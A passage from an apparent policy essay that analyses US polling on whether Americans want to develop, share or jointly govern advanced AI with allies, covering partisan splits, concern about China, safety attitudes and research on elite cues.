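The right comparison may depend on when an administration makes its offer. Before anyone has AGI, the United States is in a position like that of 1943, when it needed help and could promise a share of something that didn't exist yet. If an American company developed AGI first and the country had a clear lead, the public might feel as it did in August 1945, when only 14 percent would give up control. Once a rival had AGI too, the case for pooling efforts with allies would be closer to the one Eisenhower made after Sputnik. On this reasoning, an administration that wanted to give allies a vote would do best to offer it early. But it could not copy Roosevelt's method, because the secrecy that made the Quebec Agreement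 easy to make also made it easy to undo.

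## What Americans say about developing and sharing AI with allies

Gallup has come closest to asking Americans whether they want to build AI with their allies. In spring 2025, it ran a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology, and asked how the country should advance its AI. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 42 percent favored working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent preferred a smaller group of the country's closest allies, and 14 percent wanted the United States to work independently.

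### Partners in developing AI

Sixty-one percent of respondents chose one of the two kinds of partnership. Another 14 percent chose the third answer, and about a quarter chose none of the three. Most of that quarter presumably weren't sure, since 32 percent of the same sample didn't know whether the United States was moving ahead or falling behind in AI. Among respondents who chose an answer, 81 percent (61 ÷ 75) wanted to develop AI with other countries. Fewer than half of all respondents wanted a broad coalition, however, so both supporters and opponents of joint development could accurately cite these results.

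Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The textbook margin of error for a sample that size is under 2 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the preference for working with partners. Even if every undecided respondent had chosen working alone, that option would have reached only 39 percent.

The parties differ a good deal. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats chose the broad coalition, compared with 30 percent of Republicans. Vigers and Lall give no figure for independents, but it must be about 40 percent. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 28 percent of the sample, for example, the independents' share would be

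(42 − 0.28 × 58 − 0.28 × 30) ÷ 0.44 ≈ 39.5,

and it stays between 38 and 41 percent if each party's share is anywhere from a fifth to a third.

Nineteen percent of Republicans wanted to work alone. That leaves 51 percent who either chose the closest allies or made no choice, and Vigers and Lall don't report those two groups separately. If a quarter of Republicans made no choice, like the public overall, then 26 percent chose the closest allies and 56 percent wanted some kind of partnership. If 40 percent made no choice, only 41 percent wanted partners. In either case, more Republicans wanted partners than wanted to work alone, but a majority may not have.

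On the first estimate, Republicans and Democrats disagree more about how many partners to have than about whether to have any. Among Republicans with an opinion, about 25 percent want no partners, 35 percent want a few and 40 percent want many, so the median Republican wants a few. The median Democrat wants many. A project with a handful of close allies might therefore be easier to get past both parties than a large coalition, even though the large coalition is the most popular single answer. This assumes that people who want many partners would rather have a few than none, and that people who want none would rather have a few than many. Forethought's plan, with eight founders besides the United States, could plausibly be presented as either a small group of allies or a large coalition.

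The meaning of these results depends on what people thought they were choosing, which the three answers don't make clear. "Partnership" could mean a laboratory owned jointly by several governments, an agreement on safety standards, or buying chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, as American companies' suppliers already do. Someone who chose the broad coalition may have thought they were endorsing roughly the current arrangement.

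Respondents also didn't have to consider issues an opponent would raise, such as who would pay, who would control the systems, how the partners would divide the profits or whether a partner might leak the technology to China. They didn't hear what allies could contribute either, and it isn't obvious which omission matters more. The question was about AI in general, so the answers are even weaker evidence of opinion about AGI, where leaks would be worse and profits larger.

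Gallup's 61 percent is close to the 58 percent who favored easing the rules on sharing military technology under AUKUS, but the two results measure different things. Neither measures support for giving an ally any control over what the United States does.

The answers may also reflect their timing, because Gallup asked in spring 2025, when Americans' opinion of their allies was at a low point. Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults for the same nonprofit in June 2026, but its summary of the results, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), has no new figure on working with allies, so it doesn't show whether opinion on that question has changed. The share who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60 to 68 percent, while optimism about what AI will do for jobs and the economy fell. People who feel better informed may be more willing to pick an answer, though not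 necessarily the one that favors allies.

### Access, and the countries Americans want to keep out

Pollsters who ask about access to American AI tend to ask about enemies. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors stronger regulation of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. It gave them one argument for and one against restricting the sharing of AI software and hardware with "China, Russia, and other adversary nations". Sixty-four percent supported the restrictions, 16 percent opposed them and 19 percent weren't sure (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

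In November 2024, Morning Consult polled 4,005 adults for the industry group TechNet, and 62 percent supported a ban on exporting AI products to hostile countries, Axios reported. Support was broad in both polls, but their questions differed, so the similar results don't prove that opinion didn't change.

Neither result shows support for giving allies access. None of the polls cited here included a question about exporting AI or chips to friendly countries, and a person who wants to keep AI from China might want to sell it to Britain or keep it from everybody. The AI Policy Institute finished its survey one day before the June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's new models, so few of its respondents can have been thinking about allies as customers.

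Other answers in the survey are less favorable to sharing. Seventy percent of voters favored requiring AI companies to have strong cybersecurity to stop "foreign governments" from obtaining their technology. The question made no exception for friendly governments, though most people were probably picturing Chinese hackers, and someone who opposes theft could still support licensing the technology to Japan. But 71 percent also said that AI policy should give priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while only 17 percent preferred to prioritize developers' freedom to innovate. An opponent of sharing would therefore only need to argue that allies' laboratories are easier to steal from, without criticizing the allies themselves.

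Such an attack could work on both parties. Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to prioritize keeping AI from enemies (77 to 74 percent), while Republicans were more likely to support the export restrictions (72 to 61 percent). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* singles out this 11-point gap but calls the partisan differences on its main safety questions negligible. Even the 11-point gap is barely distinguishable from noise, because the institute's stated margin of error of 4.2 points for the full sample implies a margin of about 10 points for a gap between the parties.

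The polls show that a plan to give allies access to AI would have to guard against theft. Licensing and monitoring model weights, as Belfield proposes, would address that worry more directly than appealing to friendship with those allies, and sharing models only through an API would address it better still.

### Shared rules, inspections and a say over American AI

We found no poll question about giving allied governments a vote or veto over American AI. The closest questions are about international rules, but a treaty usually binds every country that signs it, while an allied veto would let other countries block American actions without necessarily giving anything up themselves.

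The AI Policy Institute's June survey raised the issue of control. It asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI. Respondents read that supporters say coordinating with allies would make the standards more effective, and that opponents fear giving "foreign governments influence over U.S. companies" and slowing down while China continues without restrictions. Fifty-five percent supported shared standards, 26 percent opposed them and 19 percent weren't sure. Republicans supported them by 49 percent to 33.

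This is modest evidence for the wide-room view, because most respondents still said yes after hearing the sovereignty argument. But one sentence in a questionnaire puts much less pressure on opinion than a campaign would, and the question was about helping to write standards, which gives an ally no claim on the technology.

For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about a treaty to ban weapons that use AI to choose when to fire without a human decision. A United Nations agency would enforce the treaty, and member countries, including the United States, would have to let the agency inspect their weapons. Respondents read a briefing and rated two arguments for the treaty and two against before making a recommendation.

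Sixty percent found it convincing that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage and that "we should not tie our arm behind our back". Sixty-four percent found it convincing that existing law already covers the problem. Yet 74 percent favored pursuing the treaty, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats. Steven Kull, the program's director, said in a release from the University of Maryland (2025) that people are wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI.

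It is surprising that so many Republicans would accept UN inspectors, since only 37 percent of Republicans told the Institute for Global Affairs that the country should follow international organizations' rules. The briefing may have persuaded some of them. The format also raised the reported support, because almost everyone chose between favoring and opposing the treaty. On the AI Policy Institute's question, 55 percent of all voters supported shared standards, but among those who took a side the figure was 68 percent (55 ÷ 81), which is much closer to 74 percent. The program also drew its participants from opt-in panels, and people who volunteer to spend 20 minutes on AI policy may be unusually receptive to it.

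The treaty appeals to people who fear autonomous weapons, whatever they think of the allies, so support for it doesn't mean support for doing what allies want. Britain and South Korea are among the military powers that don't back a ban, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

Americans probably also care whether other countries would give up the same thing. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed them first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). When Gallup asked about the atomic bomb, people were similarly more willing to give up control if every country did so. Under an allied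 veto over AGI, only the United States would give something up, unless the allies put something of their own under joint control.

The table compares answers to four of these questions by party. The figure for independents in the first row is the estimate worked out above.

| Proposal | Pollster or report | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI with a broad coalition | Vigers and Lall | 42 | 58 | about 40 | 30 |
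| Agree on shared safety standards | AI Policy Institute | 55 | 55 | 60 | 49 |
| Ban autonomous weapons, with UN inspection | Program for Public Consultation | 74 | 77 | 63 | 75 |
| Restrict AI exports to adversaries | AI Policy Institute | 64 | 61 | 59 | 72 |

The partisan gap is 28 points on the broad coalition and no more than 11 on anything else. Part of the reason must be that Gallup let Republicans choose a smaller partnership instead, while people in the other polls could only accept or reject a single proposal. The proposals also differ in purpose. The standards and the treaty are meant to prevent harm, and fear of AI is common in both parties. An administration might therefore divide the parties less by presenting an allied vote as a safety measure than as a way to honor the alliances, though no poll cited here tests this.

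### An international agency, or just scientists

The closest thing to a poll on international control of AGI is a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters, described in *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus 2024). Respondents went through the same process of briefing and argument. The survey covered the possibility of large, highly autonomous AI systems that could cause harm across borders. About three-quarters wanted the United States to work toward an international organization with intrusive powers to monitor and regulate large AI projects, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

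A poll sixteen months later seems to show that very few people want this. In June 2025 the Chicago Council asked 1,022 adults who should be most responsible for regulating advanced technologies such as AI and quantum computing. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz 2025) reports that 5 percent chose international organizations, 21 percent the federal government, and 26 percent a consortium of researchers and academics who specialize in the technologies. About a third chose none of the listed regulators.

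Both results can be right, because a person can want Washington to have the main responsibility and still want an international agency to inspect the largest projects. The Council's question is a good measure of what people think of first, and international bodies rank low on that list. The Maryland survey shows what people will accept after hearing the idea explained. An administration planning to give allies a say would have to explain the idea to the public, and opponents could argue against it at greater length than a paragraph in a survey.

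The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about AI much closer to AGI. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for it in September and October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at nearly all mental work.

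Survey respondents most often said that international scientific organizations should decide whether and how to develop these systems, with national government agencies a very close second. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that around half of adults favored scientific organizations, either international or independent. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), technology companies came fourth overall but first among the 15 percent of adults who knew least about what AI can do.

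The word "scientific" probably explains this more than "international" does. When the Chicago Council offered researchers and international organizations as separate answers, 26 percent chose researchers and 5 percent chose international organizations. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48 percent wanted the government to do it. Americans seem to want people who understand the technology to oversee it, and they don't seem to mind much if some of those people are foreign. That doesn't mean they want the governments of Germany and South Korea to vote on it. A shared project might gain some support if allied scientists, rather than allied ministers, sat on its board, though the allies would notice that their governments had less control.

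*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, July 2026) similarly found that respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important but preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern AI. "Multinational" is broader than "allied", since a multinational body could include China.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 17 percent of adults thought expert-level AI should never be developed, and another 40 percent thought it should wait until developers can prove it controllable and safe. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. Many Americans would therefore be judging a proposal to share with allies a technology they don't want anyone to build yet.

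That could hurt a plan to pool money and chips with allies in order to reach AGI sooner. It could help a plan that gave allies a veto over deployment, because people who want AI to slow down may welcome another hand on the brake. The advocacy group's figures may be somewhat high, since people had just read that critics warn of significant risks. But the AI Policy Institute's survey found 82 percent agreeing that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, so the caution isn't peculiar to one questionnaire. (That statement came without a counterargument, which tends to push agreement up.)

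### Whom Americans trust to regulate AI

People might accept foreign influence over AI more readily if they trusted the foreigners to use it well. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 American adults whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Forty-three percent trusted the EU and 40 percent did not. Forty-four percent trusted the United States and 47 percent did not. Only 13 percent trusted China, while 76 percent did not.

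Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI about as much as they trusted the United States, partly because they didn't trust the United States very much. Two months into Donald Trump's second term, 36 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican. Some Democrats might see allied influence as protection against their own government. That reason for giving allies a vote could easily disappear once a Democrat became president.

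The question is limited evidence about a vote, because someone could believe that the EU can regulate AI effectively and still want it to do so only in Europe. The EU also doesn't represent the allies who might join an AGI project well. Of the eight other founders in Forethought's plan, only Germany and the Netherlands are EU members. Americans might have rated Britain or Japan higher, but Pew did not ask about them.

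Pew also asked people in 25 countries, including the United States, whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A median of 37 percent did and 48 percent did not. At least half of South Koreans trusted it, but people in most of the European countries surveyed did not. These answers help explain why allies might want more than access, since the German or Dutch government would have trouble convincing voters that an American promise of access was enough.

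### A share of the gains

No question about sharing AI profits with allies has turned up either. The closest is in Bryson Gillette's survey, and it is only loosely related. Seventy-five percent of adults said that providing education and healthcare to people regardless of location or income would be a good reason to develop expert-level AI. But "location" could mean rural Ohio as easily as a foreign country, and respondents weren't told who would pay.

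In the same survey, 63 percent called a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason not to develop such systems. These respondents were worried about who would get rich, but they weren't asked which country the money should go to, so an administration may not be able to turn their concern into support for sharing the gains with allies. A voter who resents AI billionaires may still want their profits taxed and spent in the United States.

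## Whether the wish to lead in AI conflicts with sharing it

Most Americans want their country to have the world's best AI, and they could see allies as either helpers or competitors. Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's spring 2025 survey, 79 percent called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85 percent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI had already begun.

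On the same survey's question about partners, 61 percent chose to develop AI with allies and 14 percent chose to work alone. Since 79 percent want the country to be ahead, at least 40 percent of Americans (79 + 61 − 100) want that and would also build AI with allies. At most 18 percent of those who want to be ahead (14 ÷ 79) chose to work alone.

Taken literally, the answers of that 40 percent are odd, because an ally that helps build an AI system will usually end up with one just as good. They were probably thinking of staying ahead of China, or of a partnership with the United States in charge. Either idea is compatible with giving allies access or a part in the work, though the United States would find it harder to be in charge of a project that an ally can veto.

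### How much people want to lead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The total of 77 percent is close to the 79 percent Gallup found a year earlier, so the two surveys probably found much the same opinion. Pew's scale shows that a good deal of this support is lukewarm.

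Most Republicans (86 percent) and most Democrats (69 percent) answered at least "somewhat important" to Pew's question, but Republicans felt more strongly. Fifty-four percent of them chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) used a finer scale, asking 2,000 members of its American Life Panel in spring 2025 to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. Another 13 percent gave it a 5, the midpoint, which people with no real opinion often choose.

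The lowest figure, 50 percent, comes from a May 2026 YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China. Thirty-two percent said winning the AI race was very important and 18 percent said somewhat important. The think tank's summary gives the total as 54 percent, which doesn't match its own chart. YouGov also let people answer that AI is not a "race" because everyone benefits from technological progress, and 25 percent did. Ten percent said winning wasn't important and 15 percent weren't sure. Among the 60 percent who accepted that there is a race and had a view on it, 83 percent thought winning mattered.

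About three-quarters of Americans agree that leading in AI is important, and about two-fifths feel strongly about it. A quarter of voters reject the idea of a race when a poll gives them that option. Among Democrats, 35 percent rejected it and 21 percent called winning very important. People who think everyone benefits from progress should be easier to persuade to share AI with allies, though some of them might not see why China should be left out.

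The people who care most about US leadership in AI pose a political difficulty for an administration that wants to share control. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Men cared more than women (50 to 36 percent). Republicans also care more than average, and older Republicans have the least favorable views of NATO.

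### What people might conclude from being behind

Many Americans think their country has already lost the lead in AI. Thirty-six percent told Pew that China is more advanced in developing it, 12 percent said the United States is, 18 percent said the two are about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. Responses to Gallup in 2025 were less pessimistic, with 22 percent saying the country was falling behind, 12 percent saying it was moving ahead, and 34 percent saying it was keeping pace. But Gallup asked about other countries in general and about how the U.S. position was changing, so the difference doesn't prove that people became more pessimistic.

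A person who believes China is ahead in AI could conclude that the United States needs its allies' money, chips and scientists to catch up, or that sharing with them risks leaks and the country should guard what it has left.

Party differences seem to support the first conclusion. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43 to 30 percent), and they are also much more supportive of a broad coalition of allies. But Democrats like allies for plenty of other reasons, and they care less about leading in AI. A better test would compare people within the same party. Gallup could use its 2025 data to check whether Republicans who said the country was falling behind were more likely to choose partners than Republicans who said it was ahead, but Vigers and Lall don't report that comparison. An even better test would be a survey experiment in which a random half of respondents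 read that China had taken the lead.

RAND's analysis of why Americans want to lead in AI partly addresses this question. After controlling for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI applications rated American leadership as more important. It found no such link between familiarity and concern about China taking the lead. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in AI, while worry about a Chinese lead comes from a broader rivalry with China.

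If that is right, promising that allies will help beat China appeals to only one of the two motives. Someone who wants the United States to lead because AI will be lucrative would ask how much of the money allies will get. But the evidence is only a correlation, and respondents rated their own familiarity with AI. AI enthusiasts may both claim to know more about it and want more of it.

The American Compass survey has better evidence on why people support restrictions. Respondents who opposed at least some chip exports to China picked the most convincing of three arguments for restrictions. Among those who would ban all sales, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Only 17 percent chose the argument that the United States should build the biggest possible lead, and 18 percent chose the one about China stealing American technology.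 Among those who would still sell China older chips, a similar share, 18 percent, chose the argument about building a lead.

Few of these people seem to want to hoard technology for its own sake. The most popular argument doesn't apply to Britain or Japan, which is mildly encouraging for an administration that wants to share AI with those countries. But the respondents were choosing from a list written by supporters of the ban, and more than a fifth said none of the arguments was good.

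*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in major allied countries increasingly see China as the leader in AI. A government whose voters think the United States is behind may ask for better terms before it contributes to an American project.

### Safety as a reason to include allies

The wish to lead in AI competes with the wish to have it kept under control, which Americans express more often. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that 51 percent of respondents in the Chicago Council's July 2026 survey called AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next ten years. Thirty-nine percent said the social and political risks outweigh the benefits, up from 27 percent in 2025, and 21 percent said the reverse. The remaining 40 percent said they didn't know enough to judge.

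Other surveys also show growing worry about AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, returning to roughly its 2023 level. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports on five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. The questions were worded differently, but no poll found close to a majority in favor of the current pace.

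AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September for one of the larger recent polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about human control but disagreed about competing with other countries.

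When polls ask people to choose between safety and speed in AI development, large majorities usually choose safety. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred speed. Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach, while two in ten wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

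*Politico* got a very different answer in September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of its respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to put staying ahead first.

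The wording probably explains most of this. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not losing to anyone. Fox News mentioned China, but only as a reason to go fast, so a respondent could choose caution and assume the United States would stay ahead anyway. *Politico* presented falling behind as a consequence of caution, and the large majority for caution disappeared. Many Americans evidently want the country to be careful and to stay ahead, and they have to choose only when told it can't do both.

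Opponents of an allied veto would certainly argue that it could make the United States fall behind, since Germany could delay an American model while China released its own. Supporters would have to argue that allies would catch dangerous mistakes without causing long delays, or that the United States had enough of a lead to wait. The second argument is hard to make to a public that is three times as likely to think China is ahead.

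Even so, appeals to safety might reach Republicans whom appeals to friendship would not. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and 45 percent told the Chicago Council in 2026 that advanced technologies aren't regulated enough. In the Maryland program's 2025 survey, 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats favored making AI programs pass tests before companies or agencies could use them for decisions such as who gets a loan. After hearing both sides, 86 percent of Republicans found it convincing that caution is worth slowing some innovation, according to the Program for Public Consultation.

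MAGA Republicans are less worried than other Republicans. Forty percent of them told the Council there is too little regulation of AI, compared with 54 percent of other Republicans. Wanting the US government to regulate AI also does not mean wanting Britain or Japan to help.

None of the polls cited here asked whether allies should take part in AGI as a safety measure. The closest is a 2024 question from the Maryland program about creating an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Most voters supported the agency, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for (Program for Public Consultation, 2024). It would oversee all large projects, so in principle it would restrain China as well as the United States, while an allied project would restrain only its members. Voters who liked the agency because it covered everybody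 could reasonably dislike a version that left China out.

Americans are still forming their opinions on these questions, and quickly. The share who told the Chicago Council they didn't know enough to say how much AI regulation they wanted fell from 37 percent in 2025 to 16 percent in 2026. Most of that shift seems to have been toward wanting more regulation, and 52 percent now say there is too little. If allied oversight came up while people were still making up their minds about AI, the same wish for more regulation could increase support for it.

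### Less demand to contain China

The easiest argument for an allied AI project, that democracies should join forces against China, has become less persuasive. In July 2026, 57 percent of Americans told the Chicago Council that the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40 percent wanted to actively limit the growth of its power (Kafura (2026), *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). Support for cooperation was 40 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025, according to Council figures cited in *Popular support* (Zhang (2025)), an article in a Chinese state magazine. Sampling error could explain part of the 4-point rise from 2025 to 2026, but not the 13-point rise from 2024 to 2025.

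Other measures moved the same way. Americans' average rating of China on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 26 in August 2024 to 39 in July 2026, which is still unfavorable. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans had a positive opinion of China, nearly double the share in 2023, and that most still called it a competitor.

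MAGA Republicans are the exception, with 63 percent in favor of limiting China's power. Among other Republicans, 57 percent preferred cooperation. An administration that presented an allied project as a way to contain China would therefore appeal most to MAGA Republicans, the group most eager to leave NATO. Democrats, who like alliances most, are the least supportive of containment, with 72 percent of liberal Democrats and 64 percent of other Democrats preferring to cooperate with China.

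The Council's question, however, made people choose between cooperation and containment, which aren't really opposites. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that in another of its surveys, 60 percent of Americans favored cooperating with China when possible and limiting its influence when necessary. Someone who holds that view could want more trade with China and still want to keep AGI away from it.

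That is roughly what the American Compass survey found. Sixty-six percent of voters wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi Jinping that would increase economic cooperation, and 12 percent wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Yet 58 percent would ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33 percent would sell only less advanced chips, and 9 percent would sell the best. Respondents had read arguments on both sides, including that selling chips would give the United States a strategic advantage. Even voters who are generally friendly to China seem to treat AI as an exception.

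An argument for keeping the most powerful systems among trustworthy countries may therefore hold up better than one for a general campaign against China. The thaw could also help a project meant to include China eventually, because voters who want cooperation with Beijing may more easily accept concessions such as Forethought's delay of Taiwan's membership. Republicans probably wouldn't accept such concessions as easily. In an autumn 2026 survey by the Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council, they were uncomfortable with China becoming America's equal, while Democrats were divided, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*.

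### Who should gain

Pollsters have asked more about who will lose from AI than about who should receive the profits. Roughly eight in ten people told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to protecting American workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. One respondent, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Anyone proposing to send part of the profits from AGI to Germany would first have to explain what the plan would do for workers like him.

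One of Pew's questions is about AI's effect on the gap between rich and poor countries. Fifty-one percent of Americans expect AI to widen the gap, 7 percent expect it to narrow the gap, and 16 percent think it won't make much difference. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to expect a wider gap (60 to 45 percent), and people with a bachelor's degree are more likely to expect one than people without a degree (62 to 46 percent).

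Respondents who expect a gap may not want to pay to close it, since they could give that answer with regret, indifference or some satisfaction at living in a rich country. Those who do want to close it would have little reason to pay dividends to the Netherlands or Japan, which are already rich. Their concern fits better with the equity that Forethought would set aside for non-members as well as members. That share would send money well beyond America's allies, which makes it the more generous proposal and probably harder to defend to a voter worried about losing a job.

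## Whether leaders shape public opinion or are bound by it

In political science, an "elite cue" is a signal from a politician or other leader that people use to form an opinion. Suppose a voter has never heard of a plan to give Japan a vote on when to deploy AGI. Studying the plan would take hours, and one person's opinion won't decide the outcome, so the voter can reasonably adopt a trusted leader's view. Under Zaller's theory, the public should unite when the parties' leaders agree and split when those leaders disagree.

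*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) distinguishes two ways a cue could work. It may give people information, for example that experts think the plan is safe. The experts' party shouldn't matter much then, and an administration could win people over with support from scientists and generals. Or the cue may only tell people which side their party is on, in which case the administration would need support from politicians in both parties.

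### Experiments with cues

In 2012, Guisinger and Saunders ran nine survey experiments, each on a different foreign policy issue, with a sample of about 2,000 Americans. Everyone read a short description of the issue. One group read nothing more, while three others also read the same recommendation from many experts, who were described as Democrats, as Republicans or without a party. The table gives the results for three of the issues.

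| Issue and respondents | Agreed with no expert message (%) | Change with nonpartisan experts (points) | Change with Democratic experts (points) | Change with Republican experts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retaliating over China's currency: Democrats | 13 | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| Not retaliating over China's currency: Republicans | 8 | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| Accepting an international court's rulings: Democrats | 43 | +11 | +6 | −4 |
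| Accepting an international court's rulings: Republicans | 17 | +4 | +1 | +8 |
| Cap and trade: Democrats | 58 | +1 | 0 | −11 |
| Cap and trade: Republicans | 18 | 0 | 0 | +11 |

Few people in either party initially agreed with the experts about China's currency, but every kind of expert, including those from the other party, persuaded some of them. The parties already disagreed about cap and trade, a system for limiting greenhouse gas emissions, and nonpartisan experts persuaded almost nobody on that issue. Republican experts raised support for the policy by 11 points among Republicans and lowered it by 11 among Democrats, even though Democrats already favored it.

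The middle issue is the closest of the nine to giving allies a say over American AI. It concerned whether US citizens and corporations should be subject to the rulings of a body that settles investment disputes. No message had a statistically reliable effect on Republicans, but each group included only about 90 of them. The margin of error on each change is therefore about 12 points, and the 8-point gain with Republican experts could be real.

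Guisinger and Saunders conclude that expert information sways opinion on issues the parties haven't yet divided over, but that only partisan messengers matter on issues where they have. If that holds for AGI, nonpartisan experts could do the most to build support for shared safety standards, which Democrats and Republicans support about equally. They could probably do less to build support for a broad coalition to develop AI. Gallup found a 28-point partisan gap on such a coalition, about the same as the 26-point gap here on accepting the court's rulings.

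A second set of experiments used an actual ally. For *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023), 1,896 Democrats and Republicans took an online survey around the start of 2022. They read a made-up news story in which Donald Trump, Joe Biden or an unknown expert promised to do everything possible to defend South Korea, and then rated, from −5 to 5, whether the United States should defend it against a missile attack if doing so would result in several thousand casualties.

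Republicans who read Trump's promise scored more than a point higher than those who read the same words from Biden or the expert. That difference is about as large as the gap between the parties in a separate survey that gave people only neutral facts about South Korea. Biden's promise raised Democrats' support by 0.36 points, and Trump's lowered it by 0.32. Whether the story appeared to come from Fox News, CNN or the Associated Press made no significant difference.

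Attacks on the ally changed opinion more than praise for the alliance. Some respondents saw a tweet from an invented user who complained that South Korea was "relying excessively on U.S. support". Among Republicans, support for sending more troops there was about a point lower for those who saw mild language like this than for those who saw no tweet. It was another half point lower when "ripping us off" replaced that phrase. Tweets about American values and duty to partners had no significant effect on respondents from either party.

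For AGI, this suggests that a Republican president could do a lot to win over Republican voters, and that an opponent with a good slogan could undo much of it. Both effects are probably smaller outside a survey, where people hear several messages at once and have time to forget them.

Ordinary people can also provide cues. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes five experiments that the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff ran on about 4,500 adults between 2014 and 2016. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a foreign policy debate. Versions of the article differed in which politicians supported the policy and whether other survey respondents did. Support consistently rose when participants read that other respondents favored the policy. The effect of politicians' endorsements varied a lot from issue to issue, and Trump voters cared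 less than others about what party elites in Washington thought.

Kertzer and Zeitzoff measured how willing participants were to use force and how large a role they wanted the United States to play in the world. These general attitudes predicted participants' answers better than either kind of cue or anything else in the article. A voter who has never heard of AGI may still have firm views on whether foreigners should have a say in what America does.

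Alley (2023) is closer to the leader-driven view. In *Elite Cues and Public Attitudes Towards Military Alliances*, Alley divided each party into four wings by how isolationist people were and how willing they were to use force, then tested whether leaders could change each wing's opinion of forming and keeping alliances. Leaders had extensive influence, but some people's attitudes were rigid. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* identifies these people as strong partisans, both Democrats committed to alliances and Republicans skeptical of them. If so, a campaign over AGI would mostly be an effort to persuade people who are not strong partisans.

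### Ukraine and NATO as tests

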